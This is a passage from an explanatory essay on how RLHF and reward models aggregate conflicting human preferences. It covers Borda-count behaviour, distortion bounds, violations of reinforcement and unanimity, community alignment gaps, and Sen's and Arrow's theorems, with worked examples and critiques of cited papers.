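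They also show that an answer's Borda score is the average, across people, of the percentage of candidates each person likes less than that answer. No one's percentage can exceed 100%, however badly they need the answer. In a simulation, they numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's utility to everyone was its number. From 0.8 up, its utility was twice its number for half of the people and zero for the rest, so the average was still its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility. The answer with the highest average utility was worth 2 to half of the people and nothing to the others, and it has a lower Borda score than an answer worth 0.5 to everyone.

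Limiting the influence of strong preferences is sometimes desirable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that the fitted ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and equally spread out for each answer. That assumption might be reasonable for random errors of judgment, but it's much less plausible for communities, whose members tend to deviate in the same direction on related answers and care more about some topics than others.

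People's inconsistency can reveal some of the missing information. Someone who barely prefers y will often pick the alternative, while someone who badly needs the alternative will almost never pick y. Suppose each person chooses y with probability σ(η × d), where d is their gain in utility from y and η measures how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. The more reliable their choices are, the less those choices reveal about how much they care. In the example above, y wins only 47% of comparisons when η = 1, so the reward model correctly ranks it lower. When η = 10, y wins 58%, and the model wrongly ranks it higher. The ranking flips at an η of about 5.

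But noise doesn't always help enough. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users prefer an option by 1 and 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount M. With η = 1, the majority's option wins at least 51% of comparisons no matter how large M is. The paper also shows that, when the feature differences between paired answers are normally distributed, the standard fit weights each user by the variance of that user's choices, so users who are sure of their preferences count for less than those who are close to indifferent.

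### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the loss of average utility by its distortion, which is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by what the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the policy may deliver only a fifth of the possible average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose with the noise just described. (They write β for the parameter called η here, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

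If each person contributes one comparison and there are many candidates, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression, and its worst case is at least about η for large η.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
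| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For real annotators, η is probably not small. If anyone would choose one answer over another 99 times out of 100, η must be at least 4.6, since no two utilities differ by more than 1.

The proof of the lower bound uses a small community with strong preferences. With η = 10, suppose 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everybody else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Comparisons between any two answers then split 50/50. The special answer's average utility is about 0.048, five times that of any other, but the comparisons can't distinguish it, however many are collected. Collecting several comparisons from each person might help, because a method could look for people who consistently favour the same answer. But Gölz and colleagues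 prove that the same lower bound applies to RLHF even then, because RLHF ignores who made which comparison.

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. Consider three answers, again with η = 10. Two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility of a is about 500 times that of b, but b wins against c slightly more often than a does, because its few supporters almost always choose it. If c appears in the data about 22,000 times as often as a or b, the reward model ranks b above a. This ranking does harm when the reference model almost never gives c, because the KL limit then leaves the policy a choice between a and b, and it answers b.

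This example is extreme and depends on a large mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be without this mismatch. If the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves the best possible distortion guarantee in all these settings.

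The bounds also apply to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. In the worst case, its top model could be about η times less useful to the average user than a model ranked below it.

Low distortion also doesn't guarantee that any particular community is served well. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that even the guarantee for Nash learning covers only the whole population, not its subgroups. A policy with the highest possible average utility could give a small community no utility.

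### Does RLHF respect majorities in practice?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it follows a rule that can reject the majority's favourite. They answer that developers usually collect only one judgment of each pair. If every pair of answers to a prompt is judged by exactly one labeler, each recorded win rate is 0 or 1, as with majority labels. They prove that the standard fit then ranks a Condorcet winner first if the data contain one, and recovers the full majority ranking if the data are consistent with such a ranking.

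However, the "majority" in this theorem is a single person, who may be different for each pair. In Condorcet's example, if one randomly chosen voter judges each pair, A, the population's Condorcet winner, beats both rivals in 37% of cases, while B, the Borda winner, does so in 42%. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so it probably averages over these single judgments and ends up close to the Borda count again. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of limited budgets. They also show that RLHF can violate unanimity under the same assumption. If the three recorded choices form a cycle, all three answers get the same score, even though every recorded comparison of the first two favours the first.

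Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. Their sign estimator chooses scores that order as many recorded choices as possible correctly, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. In Condorcet's example, the order A, B, C agrees with 170 of the 243 pairwise votes and B, A, C with 169, so the sign estimator would put A first. The method needs no information about who made each choice. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so they use a smooth approximation.

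The sign estimator provably ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under symmetry, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so identifying the majority's choice is enough to rank the answers correctly. The standard fit can still be biased in this case.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each twin and treated the average function as the true one. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true utility vectors from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs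 ranked wrongly from about 13% to less than 8%. It also did better than sorting the twins into two, three or five clusters and fitting a reward model to each.

These results are encouraging because the twins' utilities did not have to be symmetric. But the choices came from a language model's estimates rather than from people. The twins also mostly agreed, as two twins' chances of preferring an answer differed by 10 percentage points on average. When Aouad and colleagues made the twins differ more, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

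The sign estimator doesn't help with the Pell Grant, where the utilities are far from symmetric and the majority prefers the option with the lower average utility. With an 80 to 20 split in the data, it also ranks the grant information lower. It makes the same mistake in the 70% and 30% example from the paper that proposes it, because the majority's option still wins more than half of the comparisons.

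## Do some ways of combining preferences overrule agreement even with complete data?

Balanced data would have prevented the reversals described earlier. But some ways of combining preferences can overrule an agreement between communities even when everyone has judged every option. The cause can be the voting rule, or it can be the reward model's use of one shared set of parameters to compute all its scores.

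### A shared winner that loses the combined vote

Suppose that community X has six members, community Y has three, and all nine people rank the same three answers:

| Ranking | Community X | Community Y | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Community X has a majority cycle. Each answer beats one rival by 4 to 2 and loses to the other by 4 to 2, so a rule that treats all voters and all answers alike has to declare a three-way tie. In community Y, B beats A by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0, so B is the only answer that comes first, alone or tied, in both communities.

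But in the combined vote, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, which makes A the Condorcet winner. A developer who follows the majority has to give everyone A, and training on majority labels has the same result. The Borda count still selects B, which gets 11 votes across its two pairwise contests, compared with 10 for A and 6 for C.

Majority rule violates reinforcement here. Reinforcement requires that if any options win in both of two groups, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. Voting theorists call the violation the multiple-districts paradox, because a candidate can win every district and still lose the election. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paradox can also occur under instant-runoff voting. The encyclopedia treats it as an instance of Simpson's paradox, but this example has no imbalance in who judged what, since all nine people ranked all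 three answers.

Although B wins in both communities, this is not a reversal in the sense used so far, because the communities disagree about A and B. Four of the six members of X prefer A to B, while two of the three members of Y prefer B to A.

### Why every majority rule has this problem

No rule for choosing winners can satisfy reinforcement and also elect every Condorcet winner. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick published this result in 1978, and the two communities above are enough to prove it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives a nine-voter proof of this kind.

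Suppose that some rule meets both requirements. It has to name at least one winner in X.

- If B is among X's winners, B is the only answer that wins in both X and Y, so it has to win the combined vote. But A is the Condorcet winner there.
- If A is among them, replace Y with three people, two of whom rank A, C, B and one C, A, B. A wins in this new community, but C beats both rivals by 5 to 4 in the combined vote.
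- If C is among them, use two people who rank C, B, A and one who ranks B, C, A. C wins in this community, but B wins the combined vote.

So no answer can win in X, which contradicts the assumption.

Brandt and colleagues used a program that checks logical formulas and found that the conflict already arises with eight voters, though they have no human-readable proof. For seven voters, they constructed a majority rule that never violates reinforcement, but it favours some options over others. If a rule must treat all voters and all options alike, five voters are enough for the conflict.

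A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for each first place, second place and so on, and elects the option with the most points. Young had shown in 1975 that all scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, and that no other rule does so while also treating voters alike, treating options alike and ensuring that a sufficiently large group always outweighs a small one. The Borda count is a scoring rule, so a reward model that follows it, as RLHF does under the idealised conditions described earlier, also satisfies reinforcement.

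As a trade-off, scoring rules sometimes fail to elect the majority's choice, as in Condorcet's example with 81 voters. Brandt and colleagues give a smaller example with five voters. Two rank A > B > C, and the other three rank B > A > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, one each. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same score.

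### What this means for a developer

A developer who wants to follow majorities and also keep whatever wins in every community will sometimes have to give up one of these aims. Suppose a company tests answers in two markets, finds that B comes first in both, and then trains one model on majority labels from the merged data. The model can rank A above B, even though nobody changed their mind and no new data was collected. If the company uses the Borda count to keep B, five of the nine people would vote to replace it with A.

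Donald Saari's argument about cycles, described earlier, supports keeping B. If the opinions in X cancel out, adding X to Y should not change Y's choice. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule that always elects Condorcet winners can consistently ignore balanced groups like X. But X's support for B is weak, because B ties for first there only because every answer does, and most of X prefer A to B.

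The conflict is also narrower than the theorem may suggest. If majorities in both communities prefer one answer to another, so does a majority in the combined vote, as shown earlier. An answer that beats every rival in both communities, called a Condorcet winner, therefore also beats every rival in the combined vote. A majority rule can drop a shared winner only if at least one community has no Condorcet winner. A developer who prefers majority rule can check for communities with cycles or near-ties and treat the rest as safe.

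Another solution is to treat the whole ranking as the outcome, instead of just the winner. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, and it satisfies reinforcement for rankings. If two communities get the same ranking, the combined population gets it too. In the example, Y's ranking is B > A > C, while X has a tie between A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. The communities share a winner, B, but no ranking, so the combined ranking A > B > C doesn't violate reinforcement.

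Randomising works in a similar way. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that, for any rival option, at least as many voters on average prefer the option drawn as prefer the rival. In X, it gives each answer a probability of one third, and in Y it always chooses B. The communities therefore have no lottery in common, so the combined lottery can choose A every time without violating reinforcement. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists and satisfy a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, in which any lottery chosen by both of two groups is also among those chosen by their union. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that a maximal lottery can be found by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

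This may suit language models, which already choose their answers partly at random. For a single prompt with finitely many answers and no KL penalty, Nash learning from human feedback aims for this lottery. The lottery removes the logical conflict, but everyone still gets A, so Y gets no more of what it wants. Exact duplicates of an answer don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can.

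### A unanimous favourite with a lower score

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. Real reward models can fail even this test because, as noted earlier, they compute their scores from features of the text. A simple kind takes a list of numerical features of the answer from a language model and computes a weighted sum:

r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

Here φ₁(y) to φ_d(y) are the features of answer y, and training chooses the weights θ. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such linear models can rank a unanimously preferred answer lower. This can happen even if every person has ranked every answer and each person's own ranking follows some weighted sum of the same features. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and essentially every other convex loss in common use. (Their proof contains an incorrect value, but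 correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

A constructed case with two features shows how this happens. Two thirds of people always choose the more detailed answer, and one third always choose the simpler one:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Simplicity | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score if each answer has its own | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Score as a weighted sum | −0.03 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

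Everyone prefers A to B because A is both more detailed and simpler. If everyone compares all six pairs of answers, a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each answer puts A's score 1.1 above B's. The weighted sum, however, puts A slightly below B.

The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, and the more detailed answer wins each of them 67% of the time. D has far more detail than the rest, so a large weight on detail would predict that D wins much more often than it does. The best fit therefore gives detail a weight of only 0.03. To account for C's wins over A and B, it gives simplicity a weight of −0.34. Relative to B's score, A's score rises by 0.003 for its extra detail and falls by 0.034 for its extra simplicity.

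The unanimous votes for A do push the other way. Each comparison pulls on a feature's weight in proportion to the gap between the recorded and predicted win rates, multiplied by the difference between the two answers in that feature. For A and B, the win-rate gap is about 50 percentage points, but the features differ by only 0.1. D differs from the other answers by 5 or more in detail, so small errors on its comparisons matter as much as a large error on A and B.

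Disagreement is part of the cause. Hollender and Kraiczy compare its effect to a limited budget. If everyone agreed on every pair, the model could keep enlarging its weights until it ranked every pair as people do. When people disagree, large score gaps on contested pairs increase the loss, which keeps the weights small. The longest and most frequent comparisons then influence the weights most.

Even with majority labels, a rule can overrule unanimous agreement. Ge and colleagues prove this for every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes no weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking. The rule must then contradict at least one majority, and the labels do not show which majorities were unanimous.

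### Do larger reward models avoid it?

A more flexible model could help in the example, since with enough parameters it could score all four answers independently. More generally, a linear model with features in general position can produce any ranking if there is at most one more answer than there are features, but real datasets have many more answers than that.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, provided the network's parameters are suitably limited. For each model size, they construct a different set of answers on which unanimity fails. Their polynomial construction needs 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Enlarging the model therefore fixes any particular example but does not guarantee unanimity in general. They conjecture that the result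 extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Methods that enforce agreement

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most majority wins, among those that some linear model could put there without contradicting the earlier places or any unanimous preference. The resulting ranking agrees with every unanimous preference, and it matches the majority ranking whenever a linear model can produce that ranking. But the rule relies on each person's ranking following a weighted sum of the features. Otherwise, there may be no linear model that satisfies all the unanimous preferences, and the rule then returns nothing.

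Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, remove that assumption by adding an individual correction to each answer's score. For example, if three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weight on that feature can rank the middle answer first, but a correction to its score can. Their first method uses a linear program, which always has a solution, to find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference by a fixed margin, along with the majority preferences that remain after breaking any cycles.

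However, the corrections apply only to answers in the dataset, and a deployed reward model has to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method, which also penalises the weighted sum for each preference it fails to satisfy by itself. The developer then keeps the weights and discards the corrections. The guarantee no longer holds without the corrections, so it matters how often the weights alone get preferences wrong.

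They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups of people who are deliberating. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial, the researchers sampled 500 votes and represented each statement, together with its question, by 768 features:

| | Bradley-Terry | Smallest corrections | Corrections plus penalty |
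| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.24% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.71% | 1.91% | 1.72% |
| Fitting time in seconds | 2,979 | 309 | 722 |

The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the Bradley-Terry model reversed roughly 17 of some 750 unanimous preferences. Most of these errors were avoidable with the same features, since other weights reversed only about 3. But the researchers counted errors on the same preferences they had used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and about 3,000 pairs, a method designed to satisfy those pairs should do well on them, and the results don't show whether it would do better on new statements.

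Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. Their guarantee for evenly spread comparisons covers every pair of answers, including those that nobody has compared. But they show that unanimity can fail when comparisons cover all directions evenly but the feature differences vary in length. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before training. In the example above, this alone puts A back above B. Covering all directions evenly is much harder and may require new comparisons, and the model can still contradict a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a defect, because strict majority rule would make the model switch completely from one group's preferences to another's when the first group's share fell below half.

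Ge and colleagues show that a linear version of Kemeny's rule still satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings but can violate unanimity. If they add unanimity as a constraint, the rule no longer satisfies reinforcement.

### How likely is it in practice?

Unanimity is rare when many people judge the same pair. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which agree more often. But for communities, a reversal requires only that most members of each community prefer A, not that everyone does. A smaller majority also has less effect on the weights. If 70% of each group in the example preferred A to B, instead of everyone, A's deficit would grow from 0.031 to 0.045.

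These deficits are small, and the published counterexamples also rely on two answers with almost identical features. But a small deficit can still matter after training. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the policy in the original example would give B 58% of the time, even though everyone prefers A.

Many real reward models also learn their features during training, so they can separate answers that a fixed set of features would treat as nearly the same. None of these three papers tests such a model. The Habermas data suggest that a simple linear model reverses about one unanimous preference in 45. A model that learns its features probably reverses fewer of the unanimous preferences it was trained on, but neither the theorems nor the tests give a reliable estimate for new answers. On present evidence, this failure is more likely to blur the difference between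 similar answers than to make a model prefer something that every community clearly dislikes.

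## When can no single policy satisfy communities that disagree?

The failures described so far come from the data, the voting rule or the reward model, so a developer can often fix them. But when communities want incompatible things, even a developer who knew everyone's preferences perfectly might not find one policy that suits them all.

Let S_g(x) be the set of answers to prompt x that community g finds acceptable. A policy that ignores who is asking gives every community the same answers, so it can satisfy all of them if and only if each prompt x has at least one answer that belongs to every S_g(x). When a prompt has no such answer, more data or computing power would not help. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, describes a different obstacle, where they would help, because the resources needed to represent a global population closely and robustly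 grow exponentially with the dimension of the context.

Communities may have no answer that all of them accept, even if every two of them share one. For example, if one community accepts A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, each pair shares an answer but no answer is acceptable to all three. If the answers form a scale, say from most to least cautious, and each community accepts an unbroken stretch of it, then overlap between every pair guarantees an answer that all of them accept.

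### The argument that universal alignment is impossible

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that moral disagreement rules out a policy that satisfies everyone. They describe each group by a function that equals 1 if the group finds an answer to a prompt morally acceptable and 0 if it doesn't. They then make three assumptions:

1. Every group has a definite verdict on every answer to every prompt.
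2. For some prompt, there is an answer that one group accepts and another rejects.
3. Every answer the policy gives is acceptable to at least one group.

The first proposition is that, under these three assumptions, no policy can give only answers that all communities accept. But the second assumption is too weak to prove this. Suppose one community accepts A and C, and another accepts B and C. They disagree about A and B, yet a policy that always answers C meets all three assumptions and satisfies both communities.

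The proposition assumes that, for some prompt, no answer is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues seem to assume this too, since they call the groups' moral frameworks "irreconcilably disjoint". Under that assumption the proposition is true, but it only restates the condition on S_g(x). How often real communities have no acceptable answer in common is still an open question.

The third assumption is meant to stop a policy from satisfying everyone by refusing to answer. As written, it allows a refusal that at least one group accepts. This is probably good, because there may be prompts that every community wants refused, such as a request for help building a bomb.

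The second proposition considers N groups and N answers, where each group accepts only its own answer. According to Habib and colleagues, maximising social welfare leads to a policy that gives each answer with probability 1/N, so every group sometimes gets answers it rejects. They base this on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem concerns strategic voting and does not identify the policy that maximises welfare. It says that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that always picks a single winner without using chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

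A direct calculation gives a different result. If each group gets a utility of 1 from its own answer and 0 from the others, the total expected utility is

π(a₁) + π(a₂) + … + π(a_N) = 1

for every policy that uses only these answers. The uniform policy therefore ties with one that always gives a₁ and satisfies the first group completely. If the groups differ in size and larger groups count for more, the best policy always gives the largest group's answer. The uniform policy does follow from another aim, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

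Standard RLHF would not usually produce the uniform policy either. Suppose three communities make up 40%, 30% and 30% of annotators, and each annotator chooses at random between two answers they reject. The first community's answer then wins 55% of comparisons with each of the other two. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the trained policy gives the first community's answer 38% of the time with β = 1 and 79% of the time with β = 0.1.

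Both propositions also count any chance of an unacceptable answer as misalignment. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost every possible answer, so nearly all of them would fail this standard even with a single community.

The third proposition relaxes it. Each group now rates answers between 0 and 1, and a policy satisfies the group if its answers have an average rating of at least τ. Each group rates its favourite answer at 1 and every other answer at ε, which is below τ. Under the uniform policy, every group's average is ε + (1 − ε)/N, which is too low once

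N > (1 − ε) / (τ − ε).

With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.6, two communities would each average exactly 0.6 and be satisfied, but three would each average 0.47 and none would be satisfied.

This proposition is correct for the uniform policy, but other policies can satisfy some of the communities, though never all of them. To reach τ, a community must get its favourite at least (τ − ε)/(1 − ε) of the time, which is half the time in the example. A policy can therefore satisfy two of the three communities by giving each its favourite half the time, but it can't satisfy all three. The developer has to choose between treating the three communities equally and satisfying as many as possible.

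The result also assumes there is no good compromise. If all three communities rated some fourth answer at 0.7, a policy could always give it and satisfy everyone. Compromises may be fairly common in text, because one answer can present several views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a few answers that together represent the voters and combining them into one response. This approach fails if a community objects to any answer that presents the opposing view as reasonable.

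### How much a community loses when everyone shares one reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to measure how far RLHF with a single reward model falls short for each community. Let F_g(π) be the average reward that policy π earns under community g's own reward model, minus the KL penalty. The community target π_g maximises F_g, and the alignment gap is what the community loses under the pooled policy:

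alignment gap = F_g(π_g) − F_g(π_pooled)

Diversity here means the total variation distance between two communities' preferences. For a single pair of answers, A and B, this is the difference between the shares of each community that prefer A. If 90% of one community and 20% of the other prefer A, the distance is 0.7.

To measure how distinctive community g is, they pick another community j and subtract from g's distance to j the largest distance between j and any of the remaining communities. Call the result δ. With only two communities, δ is simply the distance between them. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, their theorem states that if δ is positive,

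alignment gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L D²) × δ (1 − w_g),

where w_g is the community's share of the pool. The other symbols describe the model: D limits the length of the feature vectors, λ measures how well the features tell answers apart, and L depends on the smallest probability that the policy gives any answer.

The factor δ(1 − w_g) appears because pooled preferences are a weighted average. If the community in which 90% prefer A makes up a tenth of the pool, the pooled share is 27%. This is 63 percentage points below the community's share, or 0.9 times the 70-point difference between the communities. Reward models that predict such different choices must have different weights, which lead to different policies.

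The exact bound is unreliable, though. The last step of the proof fails to square δ(1 − w_g). Squaring it lowers 0.63 to 0.40 and weakens the bound much more for communities with similar preferences. The proof also assumes the objective's curvature is the same for every β, but it is proportional to β.

The main conclusion survives because the gap has an exact formula. The community target is proportional to π_ref × exp(r_g/β), and substituting this into F_g gives

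alignment gap = β × KL(π_pooled ‖ π_g),

averaged over prompts. The gap is zero only if the two policies are identical. The following table applies the formula to a community in which 90% prefer A, when 20% of everyone else do and the reference model gives A and B equally often:

| Community's share of the pool | Pooled share preferring A | Gap with β = 1 | Gap with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
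| 90% | 83% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 27% | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 1% | 21% | 1.34 | 2.20 |

The community's reward model scores A 2.2 above B, so a gap of 2.2 means the community gets B, the worse answer for it, almost every time. The community loses a lot when it shrinks from half of the pool to a tenth, but shrinking further to a hundredth makes little difference because it already has hardly any influence. A low β helps the community while the pool still prefers A and hurts it once the pool prefers B.

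The theorem also doesn't cover some communities that lose a lot. Suppose three communities make up 10%, 10% and 80% of the pool, and 95%, 90% and 20% of their members, respectively, prefer A. The pooled share is about 35%, far below the second community's 90%. But whichever community serves as j, some other community is farther from j than the second one is. So δ is never positive for the second community, and the bound does not apply to it.

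The theorem concerns policies trained on one pooled reward, but the exact formula applies to any policy. Two communities with different targets can't both have a gap of zero under a single policy. In the example with 90% and 20%, and β = 1, the policy that minimises the larger of the two gaps gives A 58% of the time and leaves each community with a gap of 0.35. A positive gap doesn't mean the policy is unacceptable, because a community may be content with a policy that falls slightly short of its ideal.

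RLHF with one reward model can fail to satisfy two groups even when a single policy could satisfy both. In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 on film reviews with simulated preferences, in which 80% of people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Their own training method, which focuses on the worst-off community, produced reviews that were both positive and short.

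In another experiment, the groups wanted opposite things. GPT-4 played annotators who preferred either answers that an elementary school student could understand or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups:

| Ratio of the two groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
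| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

The labels "larger" and "smaller" don't apply at 1:1, where the groups are equal in size. At 2:1, the reward model already predicted the smaller group's choices no better than chance. The researchers chose these preferences to conflict, so the results don't measure how badly RLHF serves real minorities.

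### Two communities that control their own assistants

An obvious solution is to give each community its own assistant. But local control can conflict with unanimity, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and it carries over to two communities deciding whether their assistants should talk frankly about sex:

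| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community 1 | Neither is frank | Only 1's is frank | Only 2's is frank |
| Community 2 | Only 1's is frank | Only 2's is frank | Neither is frank |

Community 1 dislikes frankness but thinks its own members would handle it better than its neighbours. Community 2 likes frankness and thinks that community 1's teenagers need it most.

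"Neither" and "only 1's" differ only in community 1's assistant, so under local control community 1 decides between them and chooses "neither". Community 2 likewise decides between "neither" and "only 2's", and chooses "only 2's". Both communities also prefer "only 1's" to "only 2's". Together, these preferences form a cycle:

only 1's ≻ only 2's ≻ neither ≻ only 1's

Whichever option a developer picks, another ranks above it because of either local control or unanimity. If each community configures its own assistant, community 2's is frank and community 1's is not, although both communities would prefer the reverse.

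Sen's theorem states that if a rule for choosing among options has to work for all possible preferences, it cannot both always respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide between some pair of options. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) extends this from individuals to groups. In this version, the conflict arises even if a group gets its way only when all its members agree.

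They also show that giving experts the final say can cause the same problem. Half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The first half believe that emissions exceed the threshold but that this will not cause warming. The second half believe that exceeding it would cause warming but that emissions are below it. If the committee follows the experts on each question, it must conclude that there will be warming, which every member rejects. A developer who lets different communities of experts decide different questions could face the same conflict.

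The two communities with assistants might solve their problem by trading. Community 1 could accept a frank assistant if community 2 gave up its own, and both would be better off than under local control. But somebody would have to enforce the deal, since community 1 would still want to make its assistant less frank afterwards.

### What Arrow's and Sen's theorems imply for RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem and an earlier theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. He required such a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet both requirements for all possible rankings.

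Mishra correctly concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers align a model democratically, but pooling is still possible. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is that a voting rule must let opinions about other options affect the choice between A and B. The Borda count, which RLHF roughly follows, already does this. Developers therefore have to choose which imperfect rule to use, and Mishra sensibly recommends that they publish it. The theorem also concerns only the combined ranking, not how well a policy based on that ranking serves any particular community.

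From Sen's theorem, Mishra concludes that a democratically trained RLHF model cannot respect every user's private preferences, and that any such model will be misaligned with every user in some way. He illustrates this with two annotators who rank three statements about a political party:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator A | It's complicated | Fascist | Not fascist |
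| Annotator B | Not fascist | It's complicated | Fascist |

Mishra lets B decide both between "fascist" and "it's complicated" and between "not fascist" and "it's complicated". The result is B's own ranking, which contains no cycle. It also respects the only preference the annotators share, which is for "it's complicated" over "fascist". Because they agree on that pair, letting A decide it instead would change nothing.

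The example also involves no private matter. Sen's theorem is about options that differ only in one person's own affairs, such as which answers that person receives. If a shared model gives the same answer about whether a party is fascist regardless of who asks, no user can control their own answer separately. Whenever two users insist on different answers to the same prompt, the model must overrule at least one of them. This follows from the condition on acceptable answers, without Sen's theorem.

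Later work sometimes repeats Mishra's conclusion without this qualification. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites him for the claim that RLHF "must necessarily override personal preferences". But Sen's theorem proves only that some combinations of preferences create a conflict, so whether a given model has to override anyone's preferences depends on what its users want.

Mishra recommends building models for specific groups of users. These models don't need to give the same answer, but Sen's paradox can still arise between them, as it did with the two assistants. So Sen's theorem is a better reason to worry about how communities feel about each other's models than to prefer separate models.

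### When there is no conflict

A single policy is enough if every prompt has an answer that all communities accept, even if they disagree about which answer is best. Preference comparisons can't show whether such answers exist, because two communities that make opposite choices between A and B may find both answers acceptable, or one of them may find both intolerable. Habib and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people which answers they accept and which they would veto.

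When communities share no acceptable answer, each can still get what it wants if the policy can depend on who is asking, through separate models or one that adapts. The developer then needs to know which community a user belongs to, and a user who belongs to two of them may face the original conflict again. Some decisions also can't vary by community. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government, which may want to adopt a single system that affects all its citizens.

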